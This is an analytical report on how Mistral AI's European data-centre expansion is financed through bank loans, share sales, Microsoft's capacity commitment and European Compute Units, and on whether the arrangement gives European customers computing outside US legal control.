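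Falling rents can also cause trouble before the contract ends, because the customer has promised a fixed price and has more reason to escape that promise as the market price falls. If the going rate halved in the example, the customer would be overpaying by $100 million a year. It might then cancel over a late delivery or a technical fault that it would have overlooked in a shortage. Lenders can reduce this risk by limiting the customer's rights to cancel, but the customer will also negotiate over those rights.

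### Dependence on one customer

CoreWeave pays its lowest margin in the table on the loan that relies entirely on Meta, and its highest on the August loan, which relies on a range of customers. Lenders apparently prefer one very strong customer to several weaker ones, even though having several should make a loan safer, since the others can keep paying if one fails. Shorter contracts also raised the price of the August loan.

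Even the strongest customer may have problems at the same time as its supplier. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, identified the customer behind Lambda's August loan as Nvidia, which also owns shares in Lambda and makes all its GPUs. If demand for AI computing collapsed, Nvidia's profits and the value of those GPUs would fall together. In June the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned about chipmakers investing in companies that then buy their chips. It also warned that borrowers could pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

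Using a separate company for each loan makes it harder to pledge the same collateral twice, provided lenders check what each company owns. Repaying the loan within about four years also limits how long lenders depend on Nvidia. Lambda's October loan spreads the risk a little more, across two customers and three groups of GPUs.

A customer's contract doesn't fully protect lenders from a weak supplier, because someone has to keep the GPUs running. Voltgrid reported that in late November CoreWeave was seeking another $4.3 billion loan based on its contract with Meta. Banks initially offered it at 3.25 percentage points over a benchmark rate, one point more than CoreWeave pays on the loan from March. Meta was the customer for both loans and the banks still expected an investment-grade rating, but some of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds had fallen below 75 cents on the dollar. The loans differ in other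 ways, so CoreWeave's own troubles may not explain the whole increase.

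## How much of Mistral's expansion could Microsoft's commitment help pay for?

If Microsoft has committed $2 billion to $5 billion over five years, its payments would equal 20 to 50 per cent of what 200 MW of capacity costs over the same period. At least half of that money would go on the capacity Microsoft uses, leaving much less for the rest of the expansion. Mistral might be able to borrow $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion against the contract, but doesn't appear to have done so by early December 2026. All these figures are estimates.

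### What the expansion costs

Mistral planned to spend €4 billion on AI infrastructure, including sites in France and Sweden, according to the Financial Times article *Mistral raises $830mn to build Nvidia-powered AI centres in Europe*. Two months later, w.media linked the same €4 billion (about $4.6 billion) to Mistral's targets of 200 MW by 2027 and 1 GW by 2030.

Mensch's figures imply a much higher cost. In May 2026 he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence that creating 1 GW takes $50 billion of investment over five years, or $50 million per megawatt (transcript in Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). At that rate, 200 MW costs $10 billion, and €4 billion pays for only 92 MW.

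The Swedish site is slightly more expensive. Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter (2026) announced a €1.2 billion investment at Borlänge, where the first phase is 23 MW. That is €52 million per megawatt, or about $60 million. At that rate, 200 MW would cost $12 billion.

Mistral hasn't published a breakdown that explains the gap between €4 billion and $10 billion. Leasing probably accounts for some of it. Landlords provide the buildings at Borlänge and probably at Les Ulis, and Mistral may count its rent as a running cost instead of an investment. It's also unclear how much of the €1.2 billion in Sweden is Mistral's own money, because Mistral and EcoDataCenter announced it jointly and EcoDataCenter will build the site.

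Mensch's $50 billion may also cover more than construction and equipment. He told the inquiry that 1 GW would cost about $10 billion a year and bring in about $20 billion, leaving a gross margin of about 50 per cent. Gross margin is what remains of sales after the cost of providing the service, so his $10 billion should include electricity, which he put at about a tenth of the total cost. If so, part of the $50 billion is five years of running costs, and less than $50 billion would be needed up front.

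The €4 billion may instead cover only the first few sites. At the Swedish price it would buy 77 MW, exactly the total for the three sites due by the end of 2027. The match is probably partly coincidence, since the Financial Times reported the figure before Mistral announced Les Ulis, and the older GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel seem to have cost less per megawatt. But it suggests that €4 billion is a realistic budget for the early sites and far too small for everything Mistral wants by 2030. Even if it covers only equipment, it can't pay for 1 GW.

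### The March 2026 loan

Mistral's first large loan was $830 million from seven banks, which Linklaters names as Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, MUFG and Natixis. Linklaters describes the loan as Europe's first limited-recourse financing of GPU infrastructure, meaning the banks have only a limited claim on Mistral itself.

The loan comes to about $60,000 for each of the 13,800 GB300 GPUs. The price of a GPU may differ, because the loan also covers installation, operation and maintenance, according to Linklaters, and Mistral may have paid part of the cost itself. At the earlier estimate of 32 MW for these GPUs, the loan is $26 million per megawatt, about half of Mensch's figure.

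The companies didn't publish the interest rate, the repayment date or the coverage ratio. Linklaters' team included an adviser on derivatives, which suggests that Mistral is protecting itself against changes in interest rates or currencies. Both kinds of protection would make sense for a company that borrows in dollars and earns much of its income in euros.

It's also unclear whose payments the banks are relying on. CoreWeave could show lenders a contract with Meta, but Mistral Compute took on its first external customers only in March 2026, the month of the loan, according to Mistral AI's published timeline. The banks may have relied on Mistral itself to pay for much of the computing, since Linklaters says the machines will train Mistral's own models as well as its customers'.

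By a rough calculation, Mistral would need to rent 8,700 of the 13,800 GPUs to outside customers to cover its loan payments, before paying for electricity, rent or staff. Mensch told the inquiry that €10,000 a year rents about half a GPU, so a whole one costs €20,000, or about $23,200. If the loan lasts five years at 7 per cent interest, as in the earlier example, Mistral owes the banks about $202 million a year. If it keeps more than 5,100 GPUs for its own use, some of the repayments have to come from its other income.

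### The September 2026 share sale

Mistral raised €3 billion, about $3.5 billion, by selling new shares in September. This was more than the €2.79 billion total for its four earlier rounds, as listed by its law firm, Orrick (2026). The round valued Mistral at about €21 billion including the new money, so the investors received roughly 14 per cent of the company.

Orrick names Samsung Electronics as the lead investor, with the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and existing investor PSG Equity as co-leads. Landauro and Howcroft reported that the three led the round jointly.

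Equity is Mistral's most flexible funding because the company doesn't have to repay the €3 billion on a schedule and can order GPUs before any customer starts paying. But the money won't all go to data centres. Bergqvist said it would go towards Mistral's models and frontier research, and Orrick lists its uses as training capacity, infrastructure and international growth.

Mistral also has to cover its research costs, which are probably higher than its revenue. In May Mensch put research and development spending at €1 billion for 2026. Mistral expects to reach $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, but that measure projects current sales over a full year, so its actual revenue for 2026 is probably lower. Mistral also has to pay its other staff and cover the cost of serving customers.

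If half the proceeds of the share sale went into data centres, a hypothetical split, they would provide about $1.7 billion. Adding the March loan brings the total to $2.6 billion, roughly a quarter of the $10 billion that 200 MW costs.

### European Compute Units

Mistral introduced European Compute Units (ECUs) on 11 August 2026, three weeks after the Microsoft deal. A company that buys them commits to spending money with Mistral over several years in return for access to computing capacity. It can use that capacity for any product on Mistral Compute and adjust the mix as its needs change.

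The Next Web lists five buyers: the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts. The same article reports that Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, told European Business Magazine that buyers commit for around five years and can't leave early.

An ECU therefore supports financing much as Microsoft's contract does, but it combines commitments from several smaller buyers. Mistral AI wrote that the group's commitments could support infrastructure "at a scale no participant could secure alone". Lenders could value five smaller commitments as much as one large one if the customers are creditworthy and the terms are similar.

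Mistral hasn't disclosed the amount of capacity, the prices or the delivery dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the five commitments add up to €50 million or €5 billion. It is also unclear whether Mistral has received any of the money. The Next Web calls ECUs a forward sale in which companies "commit money now", but that could mean either paying now or making a binding promise to pay later.

The table puts these sources of money next to Microsoft's commitment.

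| Source | Amount | Has Mistral received it? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan, March 2026 | $830 million | Agreed; amount drawn not published | 13,800 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel |
| Share sale, September 2026 | €3 billion ($3.5 billion) | Raised | Research, training, infrastructure and growth |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | $2 billion to $5 billion (estimate) | Probably not, unless Microsoft prepaid | Pays for capacity as Microsoft uses or reserves it |
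| ECUs, August 2026 | Not published | Not known | Pays for capacity from Mistral Compute |
| Mistral's annual sales | $1 billion a year expected by the end of 2026 | Arrives through the year | Research and the cost of serving customers |

Other organisations will pay part of the cost directly. The landlords are financing buildings, and Mistral shares the cost of Fouju with its partners in Campus AI. In July, the European Investment Bank was also considering a loan.

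### What would Microsoft's payments cover?

Microsoft's commitment is future revenue unless it includes a prepayment, so Mistral may not have the money when it orders GPUs. Once the payments start, they first have to cover the cost of the capacity Microsoft is using.

The amount left over depends on the price. IREN's contract with Microsoft works out to $9.7 million per megawatt-year, and Mensch's rental figure of €10,000 per kilowatt to about $11.6 million. His estimate of $20 billion in annual revenue from 1 GW equals $20 million per megawatt-year, but that includes selling tokens, the output of a model, which should bring in more than renting out the machines.

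Mensch's forecast for the Swedish site is close to the token estimate. He told the Financial Times that the site would generate more than €2 billion over five years, or about $20 million per megawatt-year at 23 MW. His forecast may also include token sales, or it may assume high rents for Vera Rubin GPUs. Microsoft probably pays less than $20 million per megawatt-year because it buys in bulk and has other suppliers.

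The next table shows what a $2 billion commitment would buy over five years at each price, based on Mensch's cost of $50 million per megawatt. For a $5 billion commitment, the figures in the last three columns would be 2.5 times as large. All are estimates.

| Price per megawatt-year | Capacity for Microsoft | Five-year cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.7 million (IREN's rate) | 41 MW | $2.06 billion | –$0.06 billion |
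| $11.6 million (Mensch's rental figure) | 34 MW | $1.72 billion | $0.28 billion |
| $14.6 million (IREN's rate plus 50%) | 27 MW | $1.37 billion | $0.63 billion |
| $20 million (Mensch's token figure) | 20 MW | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |

At IREN's rate, Mistral would make a small loss on the contract and have nothing to put towards other sites. It would also depend on the GPUs still being worth something after five years. At $14.6 million, the middle assumption used earlier for Vera Rubin, Mistral would have about a third of Microsoft's money left, or $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion over five years. That would be enough for another 13 to 31 MW, but it would arrive gradually, and Mistral might prefer to spend it on research. Mensch told the inquiry that this kind of margin pays for training models.

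These results depend heavily on Mensch's cost figure, which he gave in round numbers during a hearing. If the true cost is $40 million per megawatt, the contract makes a profit even at IREN's rate. At the Swedish cost of $60 million, it loses money at the two lowest prices.

### Has Mistral borrowed against the contract?

No loan secured on Microsoft's payments appears to have been announced by early December 2026. Mistral's $830 million loan in March came nearly four months before the Microsoft deal, and there is no sign of another large one since. Mistral is private and could have borrowed without announcing it, but it publicised the March loan, so it would probably publicise a bigger one too.

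Lenders may well wait until Mistral's Vera Rubin GPUs are running, so the lack of a loan isn't a sign of trouble. Mistral is more likely to order equipment with money from the September share sale, then borrow against Microsoft's contract once the GPUs are running. It could spend that loan on the next site.

In the earlier worked example, a five-year contract worth $1 billion supported a loan of $410 million. On the same assumptions, Mistral could borrow about $820 million against a $2 billion contract and $2.05 billion against a $5 billion one. Lenders might offer more because Microsoft is a safe customer. If they accepted the 1.15 minimum cover in CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan, Mistral could borrow up to $1.1 billion and $2.7 billion respectively.

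The lower estimate is close to the size of the March loan, so a second loan of that kind seems feasible. Even the higher estimate, $2.05 billion, would cover only a fifth of the cost of 200 MW and 4 per cent of the cost of 1 GW. If Mistral also put half the money from its share sale into data centres, it would have $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion for 200 MW, including the March loan. It would still need more than $5 billion from ECU holders, landlords, partners and new investors, unless Mensch's figure includes a lot of later running costs.

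If Mistral borrowed against Microsoft's payments, those payments would go towards repaying the loan, so the two can't be added together as funding for its expansion. Borrowing would provide the money sooner, but interest would reduce the total.

### A safer way to build, or dependence on one buyer?

Microsoft's contract addresses a problem Mensch described to the inquiry two months before the deal. He said European demand for AI was developing too slowly, so American companies were better able to invest ahead of it. France has spare electricity, and he expected most of it to go to whoever could invest first. To invest faster, Mistral needed to be surer of its future customers.

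He also said that many private customers already choose to work with Mistral for five or seven years. But those customers mostly buy models and services, and few could fill a data centre. Microsoft could take a large part of one from the day it opened, which matters because an empty 23 MW site would cost Mistral about $230 million a year, based on Mensch's figures.

At $2 billion, Microsoft would use between 2 and 4 per cent of the 1 GW that Mistral aims to reach by 2030. As BTW Media pointed out, the deal guarantees no business demand beyond Microsoft, so Mistral still has to find customers for nearly all of its target. Dastin wrote that the agreement validates Mistral's strategy, but the contract is too small to support that claim.

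Mistral risks becoming too dependent on Microsoft in the meantime. Alongside $1 billion of other sales, payments of $400 million to $1 billion a year would make up 29 to 50 per cent of Mistral's revenue. Mistral's other sales should grow before the payments start, which would lower that share. Its revenue rose twentyfold in 2025, according to heise online, but that growth rate is much harder to repeat from a larger base.

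Mistral's dependence on Microsoft would matter most when the contract ended. Microsoft could ask for a large discount on the ageing GPUs or leave, since it adds far more capacity every quarter than it would lose. Microsoft also sells Mistral's models to its own customers, so Mistral might not push hard on the price of computing for fear of losing that sales channel.

Until about 2032, a binding contract with Microsoft makes the expansion safer, particularly if Microsoft must pay for capacity it doesn't use. After that, the risk depends on how many other customers Mistral has found. If Mistral repays any loan by the time the contract ends, as Lambda plans to do with its August loan, it at least won't owe money on GPUs that Microsoft no longer rents.

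The greater risk may be that Mistral builds too far ahead because it assumes other customers will follow Microsoft. Microsoft's payments won't cover GPUs ordered for customers Mistral doesn't have. The Financial Times reported that some analysts have warned the rush to build could leave the industry with too much capacity. Mistral's largest site isn't due until 2028, and the GPU shortage of late 2026 may have ended by then.

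### Who gets the GPUs?

At least four groups want to use Mistral's machines: Microsoft, ECU holders, customers who use Mistral's models on its servers, and Mistral's own researchers. The announced sites due by the end of 2027 provide 77 MW in total.

A $2 billion commitment would take 20 to 41 MW of that capacity. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral needs "tens of megawatts" to train its models, which means at least 20 MW. That would leave 16 to 37 MW for everyone else. If training takes 40 MW instead, at most 17 MW would be left, and at IREN's rate Mistral would be 4 MW short. A $5 billion commitment would take 50 to 103 MW, so at the lower prices Microsoft alone would need more than Mistral is due to have.

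The calculation is based on Microsoft getting its full allocation by the end of 2027, which may not happen. Fouju's first 96 MW would ease the pressure on capacity in 2028, and Mistral could lease another site before then. ECU holders may also have agreed to wait. But if Mistral has promised early delivery to several customers, those promises are most likely to conflict in 2027.

Some of the capacity Microsoft would use seems to be meant for Mistral's own models too. Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter said in February that Borlänge would support developing and running Mistral's next-generation models. It is also the most likely site for Microsoft's first large block of Vera Rubin GPUs. Mistral could divide the site, but 23 MW isn't much to split between a training cluster and a multibillion-dollar customer.

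Customers of Mistral's models also have a growing claim on its computing capacity. In August the company began testing a Priority Tier, which guarantees businesses a level of service for important work. To meet that guarantee, Mistral must keep some GPUs available for busy periods, when demand from Microsoft and ECU holders may also peak.

Mistral hasn't published an order of priority. Its own training is the easiest use to postpone, because delaying it breaks no customer contract. But Mistral attracts customers largely through its models, and if it postpones training too often, it will find it harder to compete with developers that already have much more computing. In September, La Clé Publique described computing capacity as one of the assets that determine who can really train models, and said Mistral is starting to sell it.

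There is a good argument for selling it anyway. Without paying customers, Mistral couldn't afford most of these GPUs, and a site built partly for Microsoft may give Mistral's researchers more machines than they would otherwise have. The argument holds if Microsoft pays enough to leave a margin, or if Mistral gets its own share of each new site. At IREN's rate, with no margin, Mistral would take on construction and debt mainly for the benefit of Microsoft's customers.

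### Investors on both sides of the contract

Several organisations supporting Mistral's expansion have more than one role in it. Nvidia supplies the GPUs, owns shares in Mistral and is a partner in Campus AI. Microsoft owns a small stake in Mistral, buys computing capacity from it and distributes its models. ASML led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in 2025 and has now bought ECUs.

These connections affect how strongly an order indicates demand. A company with no stake in Mistral would normally buy computing only to use it. A shareholder might also buy to help Mistral borrow, or to support the value of its stake. The Next Web made this argument about ASML, writing that an investor's order is weaker evidence about the open market than a stranger's.

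Microsoft's stake in Mistral, however, is too small to explain the order. Its €15 million investment in 2024 gave it less than 1 per cent of the company. If the computing deal raised Mistral's €21 billion valuation by a tenth, Microsoft would gain less than €21 million, about 1 per cent of the smallest plausible commitment, $2 billion. The order is therefore good evidence that Microsoft wants the capacity, or at least wants the relationship with Mistral for commercial reasons.

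ASML has more at stake. Even if it had bought every share in the 2025 round, it would have received about 15 per cent of the company, or 12 per cent after September's sale. A 10 per cent rise in Mistral's valuation would then be worth up to €260 million to ASML, which could be a real incentive, depending on the size of its ECU purchase. But ASML also uses Mistral's technology. w.media described work on ASML's engineering and service diagnostics, including a tool that ASML said was 120 times faster than existing methods at similar accuracy. ASML probably needs computing, though not necessarily as much as it has promised to buy.

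Nvidia's involvement is weaker evidence of demand than Microsoft's commitment because Nvidia is mainly a seller. Mistral may spend part of any money Nvidia invests on Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia profits from the sale whether or not Mistral finds customers. Mistral's whole €4 billion programme equals only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter, so the partnership matters more to Mistral than to Nvidia. Mistral gains a well-connected partner but can't treat Nvidia's enthusiasm as proof of a market.

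The French state is also involved in several ways. Caisse des Dépôts has bought ECUs and is one of the main owners of Bpifrance, which contributed to the March loan and owns shares in Campus AI. Caisse des Dépôts may have bought the ECUs partly to support a European supplier. Its chief executive, Olivier Sichel, said in Mistral's announcement that innovating without relying on foreign companies was "an imperative for Europe".

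For a bank, why a customer placed an order matters less than whether it can pay and cannot cancel. ASML and Caisse des Dépôts could therefore be excellent customers even if they bought partly to support Mistral. The motive becomes important at renewal, because a customer that bought more than it needed will probably buy less the second time. Lenders who depend on renewals should give more weight to how much computing each customer uses than to who the original customers were.

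## Does the arrangement give European customers computing outside US control?

The arrangement gives European customers only some computing outside US control, depending on how they buy it. A company that rents directly from Mistral doesn't depend on an American cloud provider, though it still needs American chips. A company that uses the same machines through Azure remains a customer of Microsoft, which has to obey US law. A customer that runs Azure Local on its own premises in disconnected mode is hard to cut off, but it doesn't use Mistral's data centres.

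### What Smith and Mensch promised

In this debate, sovereignty means being able to keep using and controlling computing without another state's permission. Smith told Dastin that putting Mistral's models on Azure Local and on Mistral's machines would combine American and European technology "in a way that provides continuous and assured access". In the joint statement, Mensch said more generally that Mistral keeps organisations "in control of their technology".

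Customers worry that a foreign government could stop the service, or that it could obtain their data while the service keeps running. Smith's phrase covers only the first risk. In the joint statement he also spoke of Europe keeping control over its data, which concerns the second.

### The US decision of June 2026

The risk of interruption had become much more concrete the month before. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it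 switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic alone, requiring a licence before any export of the two models, and counted remote use of a model as an export. This interpretation was new, as the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. A bill then before Congress would have given it explicit power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada was already suing to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic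 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government hadn't published the letter.

The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted them on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing international partners with the government. The order ended three weeks before Microsoft and Mistral announced their deal, but nobody had settled whether the department had the power to issue it. Smith complained to Fortune (2026) in early July that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

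The practical damage was probably modest, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. It was more alarming that a European company could lose access to an American model so quickly, on a Friday evening, because of a letter it wasn't allowed to read.

The order applied to two models wherever they ran, so moving the GPUs to Europe would have made no difference. Customers who used Fable 5 through Microsoft's Foundry also lost access, while those using a Mistral model kept theirs, whoever owned the machines. The June decision is therefore a better argument for having a European model available than for having European data centres.

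Smith made that argument too. 李 writes in *微软再度加码欧洲AI布局，与Mistral签署"数十亿美元"数据中心合作协议*, a Chinese article based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, that Smith said European customers could rely entirely on Mistral's models instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. That depends on the task, because some tasks need the strongest model available. Patience pointed out that Microsoft itself hasn't made Mistral the default for regulated customers.

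### Who controls each layer?

A government can put pressure on whoever controls any layer of an AI service. The table compares three customers. Nvidia designs the GPUs in all three cases.

| Layer | Buying from Mistral | Mistral's machines through Azure | Azure Local, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Mistral's landlords | Mistral's landlords | The customer |
| GPUs | Mistral | Mistral | The customer |
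| Running the machines | Mistral | Mistral, Microsoft or both (not published) | The customer |
| Cloud software and account | Mistral | Microsoft | Microsoft's software, run by the customer |
| Models | Mistral | Mistral or another developer | The customer's own copy of an open Mistral model |

The direct customer, such as a holder of European Compute Units, has the simplest position, because its contract is with a French company that owns the GPUs and decides who uses them. Even here, the probable landlord at Les Ulis, Digital Realty, is American. It would control the electricity, though not normally the data.

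The Azure customer's computing runs in Europe, but its account is with an American company. If the US government ordered Microsoft to suspend that customer, Microsoft could close the account even while Mistral's GPUs kept running. The customer could then ask Mistral to provide the same model directly, since Medium 3.5 is open-weight, but its files, access rights and application settings would still be in Azure. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst of the company, wrote that customers find it difficult and expensive to leave Microsoft's cloud. Mistral would also need spare GPUs, and Microsoft might still have a contractual right to the ones the customer had been using.

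With Azure Local, the customer instead buys its own servers, installs Microsoft's cloud software and a copy of the model, and can then cut the outside connection so that its questions and documents stay on site. A US order could stop Microsoft from selling, updating or supporting the software, but Microsoft could not switch off a disconnected system remotely. The customer would need to check whether the software stops working without periodic licence renewal, because that would leave it still dependent on Microsoft.

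Disconnection also creates work. IO+ says the customer has to check that model updates are genuine, maintain the hardware, and keep tamper-evident logs to show how it used its data. Somebody also has to bring in security fixes physically, and the customer must buy enough GPUs for its busiest hour, leaving some idle the rest of the time.

Azure Local and Mistral's computing capacity are separate products, although the companies announced them together and Smith mentioned them in the same sentence. A customer running Azure Local disconnected uses none of the GPUs that Microsoft is paying Mistral for, so this option, the safest in the announcement, doesn't depend on the multibillion-dollar agreement.

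### The CLOUD Act

The second risk, that a foreign government obtains the data, depends mostly on the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, a 2018 US law. The act requires a cloud provider within US jurisdiction to answer a valid demand for data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad. Possession means that the provider has the data, and custody means that it is looking after the data for someone else. Control is broader, and US courts generally ask whether the company has the legal right to obtain the data, though some ask only whether it could get the data in practice.

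Suppose a French insurer opens an Azure account and Microsoft runs the insurer's work on Mistral's GPUs in Sweden. If Microsoft's software manages the insurer's files and Microsoft's administrators can retrieve them, Microsoft has control of the files even though the machines are Mistral's.

The answer could be different if Azure only passed each request to a service that Mistral ran, without keeping a copy. Microsoft would still control the account and billing records, which the act also covers, but perhaps not the content. The companies haven't published the technical design, but they said the capacity would help Microsoft meet demand for its own cloud and AI services. That makes the first arrangement more likely.

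Encryption can protect the insurer in either case. In May 2026, Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified to the same parliamentary inquiry as Mensch that Microsoft can't supply the data when only the customer holds the keys (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). This works well for stored files but is harder with AI, because a model has to process the unencrypted question to answer it. The customer would need confidential computing, which keeps data isolated inside the processor while in use. Neither company has said whether Microsoft will offer that on Mistral's machines.

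Such disclosures seem to be rare. De Bilbao said that a demand for content needs a judge and evidence of a serious crime, and that Microsoft contests the demands it receives. She said the company had never given a foreign authority data from a French public-sector customer, and she knew of one case in three years involving a private company.

The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether Microsoft was legally required to hand over data once a judge had upheld the demand. De Bilbao didn't answer yes or no, and offered to reply in writing. Chatelain took that as a yes. She was surely right, because a company that has lost in court has to comply or break the law. ActuIA had already reported that Microsoft France admitted it can't oppose an American injunction.

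The figures may also be incomplete. A French Sénat report names both the CLOUD Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers intelligence work, as laws that can compel a cloud provider to hand over data. Google's representative told the inquiry that American rules allow the company to publish only broad ranges for intelligence requests. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, doubted that any company could give an exact total when some requests are secret.

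Customers who buy from Mistral keep their data out of Microsoft's control, but the data may not be entirely beyond the reach of the US CLOUD Act. Mistral has a sizeable American presence, and US courts can claim jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the US. Mistral could resist a US demand for data more easily than Microsoft could, because Mistral's headquarters and data centres are in Europe.

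### Nvidia's chips

US export rules are a separate problem for all three customers. They can still apply after a product leaves the United States, so the Commerce Department can require a licence to export a GPU, re-export it, or transfer it to someone else within the same foreign country.

The current rules do not appear to stop Nvidia from supplying France or Sweden. Even the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, largely exempted both countries, and Mayer Brown notes that the Trump administration then chose not to enforce it. But the Commerce Department can change the rules for a single company by sending it a letter, as it did with Anthropic. It used similar letters to restrict Nvidia's sales to China in 2022 and 2025.

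If the US banned Nvidia from supplying Mistral, the GPUs Mistral has already installed would keep working, because they can run without Nvidia's permission. But Mistral would lose spare parts, software fixes and new deliveries. The ban would stop Mistral's expansion long before it stopped the existing service, because roughly 95 per cent of the capacity Mistral wants by 2030 depends on equipment that isn't yet in operation.

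A ban would also hurt Nvidia and could leave Microsoft's own European data centres short of chips, so it is unlikely unless relations between the United States and Europe seriously break down. If they did, customers that had already bought their servers would be best placed.

### Microsoft's European Digital Commitments

Microsoft had been trying to reassure European customers for more than a year before the deal. In April 2025 it promised to increase its European data-centre capacity by 40 per cent within two years, with cloud operations in more than 200 data centres. Together with earlier construction, this would more than double its 2023 capacity by 2027. Part of that increase had already happened when Microsoft made the promise, since 40 per cent growth would complete a doubling only if capacity had already risen by at least 43 per cent (2 ÷ 1.4 = 1.43).

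A year later, a progress report by two Microsoft executives, *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), listed new cloud regions in Austria, Denmark and Belgium, and new investments in Portugal, Norway and the United Kingdom. The executives didn't say how much of the 40 per cent Microsoft had achieved. Microsoft and Mistral wrote that their agreement supports the commitments, but the agreement will probably add little capacity before the two years end in April 2027, since Borlänge may not open until later that year.

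In another 2025 promise, which is closer to Smith's "continuous and assured access", Microsoft said it would contest any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel say that Microsoft has made this promise legally binding in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. Other customers, such as banks and manufacturers, have only the public promise unless they negotiate the same clause.

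Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied the same day. Even if Microsoft contested an order, it would probably have to comply at once unless a judge quickly suspended the order, and customers could lose their service while the case was pending.

To prepare for a possible loss in court, Microsoft also promised to store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use it. It has since launched a continuity partnership with Delos Cloud, which runs a cloud for the German public sector.

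Neither company has said that Mistral will have a similar role, although it would be a logical one. Mistral could in principle keep Azure customers working on the machines they already use, but besides owning the machines, it would need Azure's code, the right to run it and enough trained staff.

A board made up only of European nationals now oversees Microsoft's European activities, and staff in Europe must approve and monitor remote access by Microsoft's engineers to systems holding European customers' data. These measures make improper access harder, but Microsoft's parent company is still American and has the same legal duties as before.

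### The critics' case

The French technology site Clubic published the most direct objection the day after the announcement. In *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, Belfiore (2026) argued that sovereignty has a precise legal definition in France and that the deal doesn't meet it.

The relevant standard is SecNumCloud, a qualification that the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gives to cloud services. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the operator of a qualified service must not be subject to the extraterritorial laws of a country outside the EU. The government considers a qualified service essential when the state uses a commercial cloud for particularly sensitive data. ActuIA reports that France's health-data platform, which ran on Azure, has to move to a qualified provider for this reason.

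Google's public affairs director for cloud, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, told the inquiry that SecNumCloud can't, by design, be for an American company. Azure on Mistral's machines would also fail the standard if Microsoft is the provider. The EU may adopt comparable rules. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) describes a law proposed in June 2026 with four levels of cloud sovereignty, and says US companies can't meet the law's standards because of the CLOUD Act.

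French politicians and cloud companies were making the wider argument before the deal. Cloud Temple, a French provider, told the inquiry that some digital infrastructure must stay under European control, according to the Assemblée nationale. Chatelain pointed out that the United States was using legal tools designed against terrorism to sanction judges of the International Criminal Court. Sanctions can oblige American companies to stop serving people whom no court has convicted, and assurances about judges and serious crimes don't cover that case.

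American software also doesn't necessarily prevent a service from qualifying for SecNumCloud. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, uses Google's cloud technology and qualified in December 2025. Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud services in France on systems physically separate from Microsoft's own, and its owners designed it to meet the same standard. In both cases a European company runs the software and deals with the customer. Microsoft and Mistral could have chosen that structure, but nothing they have published suggests they did.

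Mistral wouldn't qualify just because it is French. ANSSI's rules limit shareholders from outside the EU to 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. Mistral's investors include Samsung, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the company doesn't appear to have published how much of it non-European investors own.

### What European control is still worth

Controlling the sites and the GPUs is useful even if the chips are American. When GPUs are scarce, their owner decides who gets them, and Mistral has more reason than an American company to favour European customers. The machines also stay in France and Sweden, under local law, even during a trade dispute. De Bilbao told the inquiry that no country can master the whole AI supply chain alone. She had an interest in saying so, but Europe makes no GPU that could replace Nvidia's in these data centres. Waiting to build data centres until it does would leave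 Europeans renting even more from American companies.

This argument is weaker while the Microsoft contract runs, because Mistral can't allocate GPUs it has promised to Microsoft to other customers. On the earlier estimates, even a $2 billion commitment would take between a quarter and just over half of the capacity due by the end of 2027. Microsoft may use those GPUs for European customers, but it will choose which customers get them. Its payments may also help Mistral build more capacity than it could otherwise afford.

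The Azure route is reasonable for a manufacturer that mainly fears losing one American model overnight. The manufacturer can use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models for most work and keep a Mistral model ready in the same software. It remains exposed to an order against Microsoft itself, but that would be a far more drastic step than the one in June.

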